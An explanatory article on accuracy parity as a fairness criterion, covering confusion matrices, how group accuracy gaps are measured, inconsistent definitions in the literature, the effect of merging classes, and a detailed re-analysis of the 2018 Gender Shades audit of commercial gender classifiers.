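# Predictive quality parity: comparing classification accuracy across demographic groups

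## Classifiers, accuracy and demographic groups

Accuracy parity is a fairness criterion that requires a classifier, a system that sorts cases into classes, to be right equally often for every group of people. If a program that guesses people's age range from photographs guesses correctly for 90% of men, it must also guess correctly for 90% of women. Other names for the criterion are predictive quality parity, overall accuracy equality and equal accuracy. The best-known comparison of this kind is the 2018 Gender Shades audit, which tested commercial face-analysis software on women and men with lighter and darker skin.

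### How a classifier works and how testers score it

In the notation of the textbook chapter *Classification*, a classifier is a function f that takes the observed features X of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and credit history, and returns a guess Ŷ = f(X) about a target Y, such as whether the applicant will repay. The target may be a future event, like repayment, or a present fact that nobody has yet established, like whether a bank transaction is fraudulent. In both cases, the guess is called a prediction and the correct answer is called the true label. In practice, the true label is whatever somebody recorded as the correct answer, such as a pathologist's diagnosis.

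Many tasks have two classes, conventionally called positive (fraud, disease, a match) and negative, whichever outcome is better. Other tasks have more classes. A program that reads handwritten digits chooses among ten, and one that sorts faces into age bands might choose among eight or nine.

Most classifiers learn their rule from examples. The developer supplies a training set, a collection of cases with their true labels, and a learning algorithm searches for a rule that fits them. A good score on those cases would prove little, since the algorithm could have memorised them, so developers keep back a test set that is not used in training. *The Accuracy of the Classifier*, a section of an introductory data science textbook, demonstrates the procedure with the records of 683 patients, each containing nine measurements of a breast cell sample and the eventual diagnosis. The training set held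 342 of the records. The classifier then gave each of the other 341 patients the most common diagnosis among the five most similar patients in the training set, and it was right for 330 of them, or 96.8%. The textbook says the test set must be used only once, at the very end, because a developer who keeps adjusting the classifier until the test score goes up has in effect trained on the test set too.

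That 96.8% is the classifier's accuracy, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions. *Metrics and scoring*, part of the documentation for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, gives a formula that works for any number of classes. Each prediction scores 1 if it equals the true label and 0 if it does not, and accuracy is the mean of the scores. For example, four cases with true labels 0, 1, 2, 3 and predictions 0, 2, 1, 3 have an accuracy of 0.5. A near miss also scores 0, so putting a 29-year-old in the band for people in their thirties lowers accuracy as much as putting her among the over-seventies.

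Researchers have also long compared methods by their accuracy on a test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with a public leaderboard. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or 13 errors in 10,000, and researchers now regard it as too easy to be of much use.

### Reading a confusion matrix

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make quite different mistakes. A confusion matrix is a table that shows these mistakes by counting, for each true class, how often the classifier predicted each class. The course chapter *Model Evaluation* builds one from a test set of 25 artificial cases. Suppose that the cases are patients and that "positive" means having a disease.

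| | Predicted negative | Predicted positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly negative** | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| **Truly positive** | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| **Total** | 14 | 11 | 25 |

The 12 + 10 = 22 correct predictions lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so accuracy is 22/25, or 0.88. The other three predictions are one false positive (a healthy patient classified as ill) and two false negatives (ill patients classified as healthy).

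Recall is the share of the cases truly in a class that the classifier assigned to that class. For the positive class, recall is often called the true positive rate, and the second row gives it as 10 of the 12 ill patients, or 0.83. Precision is the share of the cases predicted to be in a class that truly belong there. For the positive class, the column of positive predictions gives it as 10 of 11, or 0.91. Recall matters to someone who has the disease and hopes the test will detect it, and precision to someone who has received a positive result and wonders whether to believe it.

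The recall of the negative class is 12/13, or 0.92, and the false positive rate is the remaining 1/13, or 0.08. With more classes, the table has more rows and columns, and each class has its own recall and precision. An example in the scikit-learn documentation has six cases in three classes. The classifier recognises both members of the first class, misses the only member of the second and recognises two of the three members of the third, so the recalls are 1, 0 and 2/3, and accuracy is 4/6.

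Accuracy depends on these recalls and on one further thing, the class mix, meaning the shares of the true classes among the cases. With two classes a single number describes the mix, the share of positives, which statisticians call the base rate. In the table the base rate is 12/25, or 48%. Accuracy is the average of the recalls weighted by the class mix:

13/25 × 12/13 + 12/25 × 10/12 = 22/25

If both recalls stay the same and the base rate falls to 10%, accuracy rises from 0.88 to 0.91, although the classifier is no better at recognising the sick or the healthy. When one class is very rare, its recall has almost no effect on accuracy. *Model Evaluation* gives the example of a bank with one illegal transaction for every 99,999 legal ones. A model that labels every transaction legal has an accuracy of 0.99999 but detects no illegal transactions.

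Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and call the case positive if the score exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. Of the 25 cases in the table, 11 scored above 0.5. Two of those scored below 0.75, so the classifier would have called them negative with a threshold of 0.75. Raising the threshold never increases the number of false alarms, but it usually increases the number of missed cases. If the score is the true probability that the case is positive, a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors overall, as *Classification* explains. A user for whom a false alarm is much worse than a miss should set the threshold higher and accept lower accuracy.

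### Demographic groups in a dataset

In a test, a demographic group is the set of records that share a value of some attribute of the people they describe, such as sex, age band, ethnicity or skin tone. Researchers call this a sensitive attribute and write it A. A can also combine several attributes, with a separate value for each combination, so "women over 65" can be a group just as "women" can. Any attribute could define groups, but evaluators mostly use those on which people have been treated unjustifiably in the past. These overlap heavily with the categories protected by discrimination law, which in the United States include race, sex, religion and disability.

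The attribute need not be one of the classifier's inputs. A bank may leave sex out of its loan model, but anyone measuring how well the model works for women still needs to know which applicants were women. Leaving the attribute out also does not prevent a model from using information about it. *Classification* points out that many features slightly correlated with sex, such as the websites in a browsing history, can together reveal it quite reliably.

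To compare groups, we split the test set by A and compute the same figures for each part. Each group has its own confusion matrix, which gives its class mix, recalls, precisions and accuracy. The course chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* notes that most statistical definitions of group fairness differ only in which of these figures must be equal across groups.

A single overall accuracy figure can leave out a lot. In an invented example, a company tests a classifier on 10,000 people, 9,000 from one group and 1,000 from another.

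| | People | Correct | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger group** | 9,000 | 8,775 | 225 | 97.5% |
| **Smaller group** | 1,000 | 725 | 275 | 72.5% |
| **Everyone** | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

A buyer who reads only the bottom row expects one error in 20 cases. The error rate for the smaller group is more than one in four, 11 times the rate for the larger group. More than half of the errors are in the smaller group, which makes up a tenth of the people tested.

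Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies weighted by their size, so a small group has little effect on it. If overall accuracy is 95%, the accuracy for a group that makes up a tenth of the test set could be anything from 50% to 100%. For a group that makes up 5% or less, it could be as low as 0%. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example with 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B has an overall accuracy of 90%.

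The bottom row also depends on how many people the company recruited from each group. With 5,000 from each, the same classifier would have scored 85%. Google's *Fairness*, a page from its machine-learning course, warns that precision and recall have the same weakness when testers compute them for everyone together. Language model rankings have it too, according to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of public leaderboards that rank models by overall scores.

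### Why people began to compare groups

Barocas and colleagues use the term "disaggregated evaluation" for reporting performance separately for each group. Medicine did this before it became widespread in computing. The US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results broken down by race, gender and age. Face recognition researchers have reported results by the same categories since the early 2000s, Barocas and colleagues write. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested commercial systems for decades, first published its own breakdown in 2019.

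One motive was product quality, since a system that fails more often for some people serves them worse, even if it works well on average. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy by Renee Shelby and colleagues, calls this quality-of-service harm and lists it among the main types of harm. The people affected may feel alienated, have to do extra work, or lose some or all of the benefit the system was supposed to provide. For example, someone whose dictation software often gets their words wrong has to repeat and correct them, and may stop using it. By the time Barocas and colleagues wrote, there was already evidence of such failures outside face analysis. Five commercial speech-recognition systems had much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white ones, and six systems for recognising household objects did substantially worse on photographs from lower-income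 countries and households.

The other motive was that errors can affect decisions about people, including people who never chose to use the system. If this leads to an unequal distribution of opportunities, resources or information, researchers call it allocative harm, a term that *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses alongside quality-of-service harm. The stakes are higher in policing, where an error can deprive someone of their liberty. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, inspectors found in November 2026 that some British investigators did not know that a face match was only a lead and needed further enquiries before an arrest. The inspectors also found that the software was more likely to wrongly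 flag people from ethnic minorities. In a letter about police use of the technology, a UK parliamentary committee cited a figure from the campaign group Liberty that the software forces used was, at certain settings, 100 times more likely to produce a false match for an Asian face than for a white one.

Such differences have persisted despite large improvements in the technology. NIST's tests of software that checks whether two photographs show the same person still find disparities between demographic groups, as Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026).

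A classifier can be equally accurate for every demographic group and still be unfair, because accuracy counts all errors the same. In the police example, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest and a missed match cannot. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) also argues that a model which does as well as possible for every group will generally not do equally well for all of them, because the data differ from group to group. The question about accuracy parity is therefore when equal accuracy is a good sign that a classifier is fair, and when a classifier with unequal accuracy may still be fair.

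## What equal accuracy means for a classifier with many classes

A classifier satisfies accuracy parity when the probability of a correct prediction is the same in every group. In symbols, with Ŷ for the prediction and Y for the true label:

P(Ŷ = Y | group a) = P(Ŷ = Y | group b), for every pair of groups a and b

The formula depends only on whether the prediction matches the label, so it works for any number of classes. It also works for any number of groups, since the equation has to hold for every pair. To check for parity, an evaluator compares the accuracies from the groups' confusion matrices.

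Equal accuracy requires only that a classifier be right equally often in every group. A classifier that is always right meets this requirement, with 100% accuracy in every group. So does a useless one that picks one of K classes uniformly at random, because its average accuracy is 1/K in every group, whatever the class mix.

In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) called this requirement "overall accuracy equality" and credited it to a 2016 work by Richard Berk. They studied software that makes predictions such as whether a prisoner released on parole will be arrested again. They wrote the formula for two classes, as true positives plus true negatives divided by all cases, and added that their fairness definitions also apply with more than two outcomes. They wrote that people seldom used this definition because it does not separate accuracy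 for those who fail on parole from accuracy for those who succeed. It also treats a true negative as being as desirable as a true positive. If that is wrong, they said, the evaluator needs a version that weights the outcomes by how desirable they are.

The version for many classes appears as a new contribution in a paper by Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. The formula is the one above, and the paper itself notes that the two-class version is just a special case of it, so the novelty is slight. The paper's taxonomy is more useful. It sorts fairness measures by the condition they test:

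- Independence: the classifier distributes its predictions in the same way in every group, whatever the true labels are.
- Separation: it does so among people with the same true label. This is equalized odds.
- Sufficiency: among people with the same prediction, the true labels have the same distribution in every group.

Equal accuracy has a separate heading because it is not equivalent to any of the three. Grazioso and colleagues also call equalized odds strictly stronger than equal accuracy, but a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still have unequal accuracy when the groups have different class proportions.

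### Measuring the size of a gap

Measured accuracies are rarely exactly equal across groups, if only because of chance, so evaluators need to quantify the difference. The simplest measure is the accuracy gap, which is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest. Grazioso and colleagues use the largest difference between groups for all their measures, reasoning that a system should be judged by its worst disparity.

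The largest difference depends on how finely the evaluator divides people. In a test on US census records, the same paper reports a gap of 3.7 percentage points between the sexes, 3.1 between white and non-white people, and 6.4 among the four combinations of sex and race. The last figure cannot be smaller than either of the other two. Accuracy for women, for example, is a weighted average of accuracy for white women and for non-white women, so one of those groups must be at or below the average and the other at or above it.

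Another option is a ratio, either of accuracies or of error rates. When errors are rare, differences and ratios can rank two systems in opposite orders, as in this invented comparison:

| | Group 1 accuracy | Group 2 accuracy | Difference | Ratio of accuracies | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Face matcher** | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 points | 0.996 | 5 |
| **Age estimator** | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 0.857 | 1.33 |

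The difference in error rates between the groups is 25 times as large for the age estimator as for the face matcher. Per 1,000 people, group 2 has 100 more errors than group 1 with the age estimator and 4 more with the face matcher. By the ratio of error rates, however, the face matcher is much more unequal, since members of group 2 are five times as likely as members of group 1 to experience an error. Both descriptions are correct. Planning staff to handle complaints requires the difference, while judging whether rare but serious errors fall disproportionately on one group requires the ratio.

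The ratio of accuracies is the least informative of these figures, because it stays close to 1 whenever both accuracies are high. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a common rule that one group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 80% of the other's, in line with the four-fifths rule in American discrimination law. Applied to accuracy instead, this rule would be very lenient. A system with 98% accuracy for one group and 79% for another would pass, although the second group's error rate is more than ten times the first's.

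Some evaluators report the lowest group accuracy instead of a gap. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues, 2025), a study of methods for editing trained models, reports accuracy for each group along with worst-group results. The lowest accuracy can improve while the gap widens. If a new version of a classifier raises accuracy from 80% to 85% for one group and from 82% to 95% for another, the gap grows from 2 points to 10.

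The evaluator turns any of these numbers into a pass or a fail by setting a tolerance, usually written ε, and accepting a classifier whose gap is smaller. Grazioso and colleagues describe this as common practice and do not propose a value. With ε at 5 points, the face matcher in the table would pass and the age estimator would fail. A limit of 2 on the ratio of error rates would reverse both results.

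A more ambitious approach compares each group's accuracy with how predictable that group is. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro, 2025) tested how well several language models, now long superseded, predicted survey respondents' votes and opinions from facts such as age, education and party sympathy. On abortion, GPT-4 was right for 61% of American respondents and 52% of Chilean ones. The paper then divided each figure by a baseline, the accuracy of a random forest, which is a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest was right for 70% of the Americans and 97% of the Chileans, so GPT-4's accuracy was 87% of the baseline for Americans and 54% for Chileans, and the gap between the two groups grew from 9 points to 33.

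That adjustment is only as reliable as the baseline. The researchers deliberately trained the forest on the same answers it then predicted, to get an upper limit. A forest can partly memorise such answers, so the 97% may reflect memorisation as much as how predictable Chilean opinion is.

### One name for several requirements

Authors use the terms "accuracy parity" and "overall accuracy equality" for requirements that can give very different results on the same predictions. Suppose a program sorts photographs into three age bands, and a tester tries it on 100 people from each of two groups. Each row below shows the people whose true age is in one band.

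| Group A | Predicted 30 or under | Predicted 31–59 | Predicted 60 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly 30 or under** | 36 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| **Truly 31–59** | 3 | 24 | 3 | 30 |
| **Truly 60 or over** | 6 | 6 | 18 | 30 |

| Group B | Predicted 30 or under | Predicted 31–59 | Predicted 60 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly 30 or under** | 28 | 6 | 6 | 40 |
| **Truly 31–59** | 3 | 24 | 3 | 30 |
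| **Truly 60 or over** | 2 | 2 | 26 | 30 |

The diagonal adds up to 78 in both groups, so accuracy is 78% in both and the program satisfies accuracy parity exactly. But it works less well for young people in group B, where it recognises 28 of the 40 youngest (70%), than in group A, where it recognises 36 of 40 (90%). Among the oldest, it is right for 26 people in group B and 18 in group A, which offsets the difference of eight among the youngest.

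The next table applies the competing definitions to these two groups. If a definition gives separate figures for each age band, the table lists them from youngest to oldest.

| Quantity that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| **Recall for each class** | 90%, 80%, 60% | 70%, 80%, 86.7% | 26.7 points |
| **Accuracy for each class against the rest** | 87%, 86%, 83% | 83%, 86%, 87% | 4 points |
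| **Precision for each class** | 80%, 75%, 78.3% | 84.8%, 75%, 74.3% | 4.8 points |
| **Sum of the precisions** | 2.333 | 2.341 | 0.009 |

Equal recall for each class is the most common substitute for equal accuracy. Beretta, Santangelo and colleagues (2019), in *The invisible power of fairness. How machine learning shapes democracy*, give the correct formula for accuracy parity, but they explain it as black and white people having the same chance of being correctly classified as "low risk" if they are low risk, and as "high risk" if they are high risk. Read literally, that requires equal recall for each of the two classes separately. According to Grazioso and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Julien Rouzot and colleagues went further and used the name "overall accuracy" for equal recall in every class. Grazioso and colleagues propose calling that requirement "diagonal equality" instead.

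Abeliuk and colleagues credit Berk and colleagues with overall accuracy equality but say that, with many classes, accuracy for each class must be balanced across groups. This could mean recall for each class, or accuracy in distinguishing each class from all the others. In the example, the gap between groups is 26.7 points under the first measure and 4 points under the second. Berk and colleagues' definition doesn't require either measure to be equal across groups.

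Grazioso and colleagues report that *Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) also uses the name overall accuracy equality for a criterion based on precision, which requires the sum of the precisions of all classes to be the same in every group. This sum would equal accuracy if each precision were first multiplied by the share of people whom the program put in that class. For group A, the weighted sum is 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.32 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.783 = 0.78. The unweighted sum is not a proportion, and it counts a class that the program hardly ever predicts as much as the one it predicts most often.

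Grazioso and colleagues also propose "off-diagonal equality", which requires each kind of mistake to be equally frequent in every group, among people with the same true label. They prove that a classifier with perfect off-diagonal equality also satisfies equalized odds, because the shares in each row add up to 1. If all the mistakes are equally frequent across groups, the correct predictions must be too. When equality is imperfect, the two measures can give gaps of different sizes. In the age example, the largest difference in any one kind of mistake is 13.3 points, for people aged 60 or over whom the program puts in one of the younger bands. The equalized odds gap is 26.7 points, because it also includes recall. An auditor who tolerates gaps of up to 20 points would therefore pass the program on off-diagonal equality but fail it on equalized odds.

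Predictive parity is different from all of these, although its name is similar to "predictive quality parity", another name for accuracy parity. It requires equal precision, usually for the positive class alone. In an invented example by Berk and colleagues, an algorithm correctly classifies 600 of 1,000 women on parole and 900 of 1,500 men. Accuracy is 60% for both groups, so accuracy parity holds. But among the people predicted to fail on parole, 60% of the women and 75% of the men do fail, so predictive parity does not hold. Mayson's legal article *Bias In, Bias Out* also lists an equal rate of correct classification and predictive parity as separate measures.

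Surveys of the field sometimes confuse these criteria. Carey and Wu at one point tie predictive parity to true positive rates, which are recalls, and they classify overall accuracy equality under independence. But accuracy depends on the true labels, which independence ignores. The age program is equally accurate for both groups, yet it violates independence because it puts 45% of group A and 33% of group B in the youngest band. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes equalized odds as requiring equally high accuracy in all groups. Berk's group contributed to the confusion by naming equal recalls "conditional procedure accuracy equality" and equal precisions "conditional use accuracy equality". A reader who finds a claim of "equal accuracy" in a paper or product document should therefore look for the formula.

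### Reducing many classes to two

Most fairness software and research deals with two classes. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues write that fairness measures for more classes have no widely accepted standard, and they use only two. Their photographs were labeled with each person's age in years, which they reduced to "30 or under" and "over 30". This split counts mistaking a 29-year-old for a 31-year-old as an error, but not mistaking a 35-year-old for a 75-year-old.

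A cut like this can create an accuracy gap where there was none. If the tester in the age example merges the two older bands, confusions between them no longer count as errors. Group A had nine such confusions (3 + 6) and group B had five (3 + 2), so accuracy rises to 87% in group A and 83% in group B. Merging the two younger bands instead gives 83% in group A and 87% in group B, while merging the youngest and oldest bands gives 86% in both. The predictions are the same each time, so which group appears to get worse service depends only on the choice of cut.

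The general rule, when a tester merges classes after the classifier has made its predictions, is:

accuracy after merging = accuracy before merging + share of people confused among the merged classes

The gap between two groups therefore changes whenever the groups differ in how often the classifier confuses the merged classes.

Grazioso and colleagues tested how much this matters on two real datasets. One was Adult, a set of 48,842 US census records commonly used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They split the people at or below that income by education, which gave three classes: low income with less education (39% of the records they kept), low income with more education (36%) and high income (25%). They removed education from the inputs because it would have revealed part of the answer, and trained a random forest on the rest. They trained and tested it ten times,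 using nine tenths of the data for training and the remaining tenth for testing each time, and averaged the results.

They then reduced the task to one class against the rest, either by merging the forest's three-class predictions or by merging the classes first and training a new two-class forest. On the three classes, the accuracy gap between men and women was 0.037. With high income against the rest, it was more than three times as large, at 0.125 by the first method and 0.124 by the second.

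The other dataset recorded whether university students had dropped out (32%), were still enrolled (18%) or had graduated (50%). The table shows the accuracy gaps for both datasets. The two-class figures use the second method.

| Data and groups | Three classes | Smallest gap, one class against the rest | Largest gap, one class against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult, by sex** | 0.037 | 0.018 (low income, less education) | 0.124 (high income) |
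| **Adult, white and non-white** | 0.031 | 0.012 (low income, more education) | 0.061 (high income) |
| **Students, by gender** | 0.054 | 0.021 (graduated) | 0.059 (dropped out) |
| **Students, by gender and international status** | 0.243 | 0.165 (dropped out) | 0.404 (enrolled) |

In each row, one two-class split makes the classifier look fairer than the three-class figure does, and another makes it look less fair. The last row is the least reliable because international men made up only 0.68% of the students, so a few predictions that were right or wrong by chance could change their accuracy a lot. The gap in that row also depended on how the classes were reduced to two. For graduates against the rest, it was 0.342 with a new two-class forest and 0.174 with merged predictions.

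Grazioso and colleagues attribute the figure of 0.404 to the rarity of the "enrolled" class. When a forest separates 18% of students from the other 82%, it does best by favouring the majority. It correctly classified 92% of the students who were not enrolled and only 42% of those who were. The groups differed in class mix and in how well the forest classified the majority, and these differences produced a large difference in accuracy.

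The paper does not explain the rise in the Adult data, but the rule for merged classes accounts for most of it. Without education among its inputs, the forest had trouble telling the two low-income classes apart. It was right 66% of the time on three classes, while the two-class forest for high income was right 84% of the time, which suggests that about half of the three-class errors were confusions between the two low-income classes. Merging those classes removes these errors. For the gap between the sexes to go from 0.037 to 0.125, the sex with the higher two-class accuracy must have had a higher rate of these confusions, by about 9 percentage points if it was already ahead on three classes and about 16 if it was behind.

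That sex is almost certainly women. Only people in one low-income class can be misclassified into the other, and in the Adult data far fewer women than men earn over $50,000. The forest's predictions reflect this, with a 27-percentage-point gap between the shares of men and women it put in the high-income class. Women therefore had more of the errors that disappear when the two low-income classes are merged. After merging, the forest only has to predict who earns over $50,000, which is easier in a group where few people do.

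Grazioso and colleagues call 0.124 an overestimate of the true disparity, which seems too strong. It correctly measures the gap between the sexes in how often the software is right about who has a high income. That was the dataset's original task, and the researchers created the three-class version. A lender who looks only at whether an applicant earns more than $50,000 should care about the 0.124, and an agency that treats each of the three classes differently should care about the 0.037. The researchers' own principle, that auditors should compute fairness on the decision actually taken, supports this reading better than it supports calling 0.124 an overestimate.

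Their warning about audits holds in either case. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, and for many such systems the duty applies from December 2, 2027. The Act does not specify which measure to use or which classes to compute it on, so a provider could formally meet the duty by running a two-class assessment on a system that chooses among many classes. On the Adult data, a provider could report a gap between the sexes of 0.018 or 0.124, depending on the cut it chose.

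## The Gender Shades audit and the follow-up tests

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold access to software that guessed whether a photographed face was a man's or a woman's. None of the companies reported in their documentation how accurate the software was on existing tests. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) ran all three systems on the same photographs and found that they misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

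Joy Buolamwini began the project as a master's student at MIT. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she told a committee of the US House of Representatives that facial analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

### Who was missing from the existing datasets

Researchers already had large collections of faces, but few of the people in them had dark skin. Buolamwini and Gebru examined IJB-A, which NIST released in 2015 as a geographically diverse set of public figures, and Adience, a 2014 collection that was a standard test for gender and age classification. They labelled one photograph of each person by skin type. The table compares the results with those for the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, the dataset they went on to build.

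| Dataset | People labelled | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IJB-A** | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| **Adience** | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| **Pilot Parliaments** | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

IJB-A had only 22 darker-skinned women, so a single mistake would have changed the error rate for that group by 4.5 percentage points. Another popular collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was about 78% male and 84% white by one estimate. The developers of one face recognition system had reported 97.35% accuracy on it without a breakdown by race or gender. The makers of some collections had gathered the pictures with face-detection software, so faces that the software missed never entered the test.

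The US government's tests had a similar omission. Ngan and Grother (2015), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, tested nine gender classifiers on almost a million visa photographs and police mugshots. All nine were less accurate for women than for men, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. The report also compared visa applicants from 14 places, but none of these was in Africa or the Caribbean.

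### 1,270 members of parliament

For the new benchmark, Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits from parliamentary websites. Members of parliament are public figures with known names, and the licences allowed the portraits to be reused. They chose countries that ranked high for the share of women in parliament, to get similar numbers of women and men. They took three countries in northern Europe and three in Africa to get a wide range of skin types: Sweden (349 people), Finland (197), Iceland (63), South Africa (437), Senegal (149) and Rwanda (75).

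Buolamwini and Gebru grouped people by skin type rather than race. Skin tone varies widely among people who identify as Black, so a test set of lighter-skinned Black people would reveal little about how well software works on darker skin. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. The labels follow the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk and which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. Buolamwini, Gebru and a third annotator labelled the photographs, and a dermatologist then decided the final skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker" to reduce the effect of small labelling errors, since a skin type judged from a photograph can easily be one type out. They acknowledged that the scale is coarse and covers light skin in more detail than dark skin.

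The gender labels came from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance, so they record how the annotators perceived each person. Buolamwini and Gebru called the two categories, "male" and "female", reductionist, but the commercial systems returned only those labels, so the audit had to use them too.

Gender Shades tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in April and May 2017. It included Microsoft and IBM for their market share and their large investments in AI. It included Face++ to check whether gender classification followed a pattern that earlier research had found in face recognition, where Western and Asian systems each tended to work better on their own region's population.

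### Error rates for the four groups

The table shows the share of each group that each system misclassified.

| System | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| **Face++** | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| **IBM** | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's system misclassified roughly 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the system. For the women with the darkest skin, Bailiwick Express reported error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for two of the three systems, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

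Breaking the results down by only gender or only skin type would have hidden much of this. Microsoft's error rate for all women was 10.7%, about half its rate for darker-skinned women and six times its rate for lighter-skinned women. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but almost all of these errors were on women. It did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

The classifiers would also have scored much better overall on the older datasets. If we apply the same group error rates to a test set with IJB-A's group proportions, IBM's overall error rate falls from 12.1% to about 5%, and Microsoft's from 6.3% to about 2%.

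### The metric behind the numbers

The paper's results table gives these error rates as 100% minus "PPV" (positive predictive value, or precision), but a calculation from the published percentages shows that the values labeled PPV are recalls.

The benchmark contained about 567 women and 703 men. Suppose that Microsoft's error rates of 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men are the shares of women and men that the system misclassified. The confusion matrix is then approximately:

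| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 506 | 61 | 567 |
| **Men** | 18 | 685 | 703 |
| **Total** | 524 | 746 | 1,270 |

The precision is 506/524, or 96.6%, for "female" and 685/746, or 91.8%, for "male". The paper's table has 96.5% and 91.7%, and the small differences come from calculating with rounded percentages. But the table lists these figures under "TPR", the true positive rate, or recall, so the labels for precision and recall are swapped.

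Microsoft's figures alone do not quite settle whether the table swapped the names PPV and TPR, because they also come within about a point of fitting the names as printed. The Face++ figures are clearer. If its printed PPV of 78.7% for women were precision and its TPR of 98.9% were recall, the system would have labelled about 713 people female, including 152 men. It would then have recognised 78% of the men, but the table gives 85.1%. With the names swapped, the calculation gives 85.2%.

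The paper's "false positive rate" fits the same explanation. For women, it is 8.3% with Microsoft's system, close to the share of "male" labels given to women (61 of 746). Swapping the rows and columns of the confusion matrix gives all three measures as printed.

Buolamwini and Gebru's commentary is consistent with the calculation. They interpret the high "true positive rates" for women to mean that a prediction of "female" is more likely to be correct than a prediction of "male", which is precision. They also say that they follow NIST's practice, but Ngan and Grother define accuracy for women as the share of female images that are classified correctly, which is recall.

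The mistake does not affect the main finding, because the error rates are accurate measures of how often each system misclassified each group. But a reader who takes the heading literally would conclude that 34.7% of the darker-skinned people whom IBM's system labelled female were men, when the correct figure is 17.7%.

The closest published discussion is *Are positive predictive values (PPV) a good criterion?*, part of a book chapter about charts of the Gender Shades results. It recalculates precision from the number of people in each group and finds that "male" labels were mostly less reliable than "female" ones, the opposite of what the column headed PPV suggests. The chapter does not mention this contradiction. *My Kind of Woman* (2024), a later test of gender classifiers, describes PPV in words as precision but gives the formula for recall.

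### When gender is both the group and the answer

In Gender Shades, gender both defines the groups and is the label the software predicts. Every woman has the true label "female", so accuracy for women is the recall of the class "female", and accuracy for men is the recall of the class "male". In most other comparisons, each group contains people from every class. For example, some loan applicants of either sex will repay and others will not.

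A developer can trade recall for women against recall for men by moving the classification threshold. Suppose a classifier scores each face for femaleness and labels it female if the score is above 0.5. At that threshold, it misclassifies 20 of 100 women and 1 of 100 men. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.4, it might misclassify 8 of each. This would close the 19-point gap without changing any of the scores.

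Ngan and Grother measured this trade-off on real software. A system that has to be 99% sure of admitting only women, such as one controlling entry to a women-only area, would wrongly turn away 10% of the women. They also suggested lowering the threshold for older people, because all the algorithms misclassified older women as men more often than younger women. The best algorithm correctly classified 97% of women aged 21 to 30 and 84% of those aged 71 to 80. Among visa applicants from Taiwan and Japan, however, most of the algorithms misclassified men more often than women.

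The threshold probably explains some of the difference between women and men in Gender Shades. Face++ labelled about 819 of the 1,270 people male when only 703 were men, so it classified men almost perfectly and women poorly. Buolamwini and Gebru complained that the companies had chosen the thresholds and gave customers no way to adjust them. Only IBM returned a confidence score with each answer, and the scores tended to be lowest for darker-skinned women.

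The gap by skin type is an ordinary accuracy gap, because both groups contain women and men. Women made up 46% of the darker-skinned group and 43% of the lighter-skinned group, so gender mix can explain very little of the difference in accuracy. IBM's system misclassified 22.4% of darker-skinned people and 3.2% of lighter-skinned people, a gap of 19.2 percentage points.

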